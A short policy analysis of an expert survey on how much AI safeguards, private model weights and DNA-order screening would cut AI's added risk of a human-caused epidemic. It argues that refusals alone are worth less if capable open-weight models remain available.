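The best available comparison of AI safeguards with other controls comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey. The median expert put the annual risk of a major human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The median fell to 0.4% when the experts also assumed that AI companies had strengthened their safeguards and kept their leading models' weights private, and that major economies required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

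On these figures, the measures would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added, or about 89%. That doesn't show how much refusals would achieve by themselves, because two measures that each removed about two-thirds of the added risk would together have nearly the same effect as one that removed almost 90% and another that did nothing. The AI measures also included a ban on releasing the weights of leading models, which would limit attackers' ability to switch to a model that doesn't refuse. If capable open-weight models remain available, refusals will prevent less harm than in the scenario the experts considered, while DNA screening will still apply to anyone who has to order the material.
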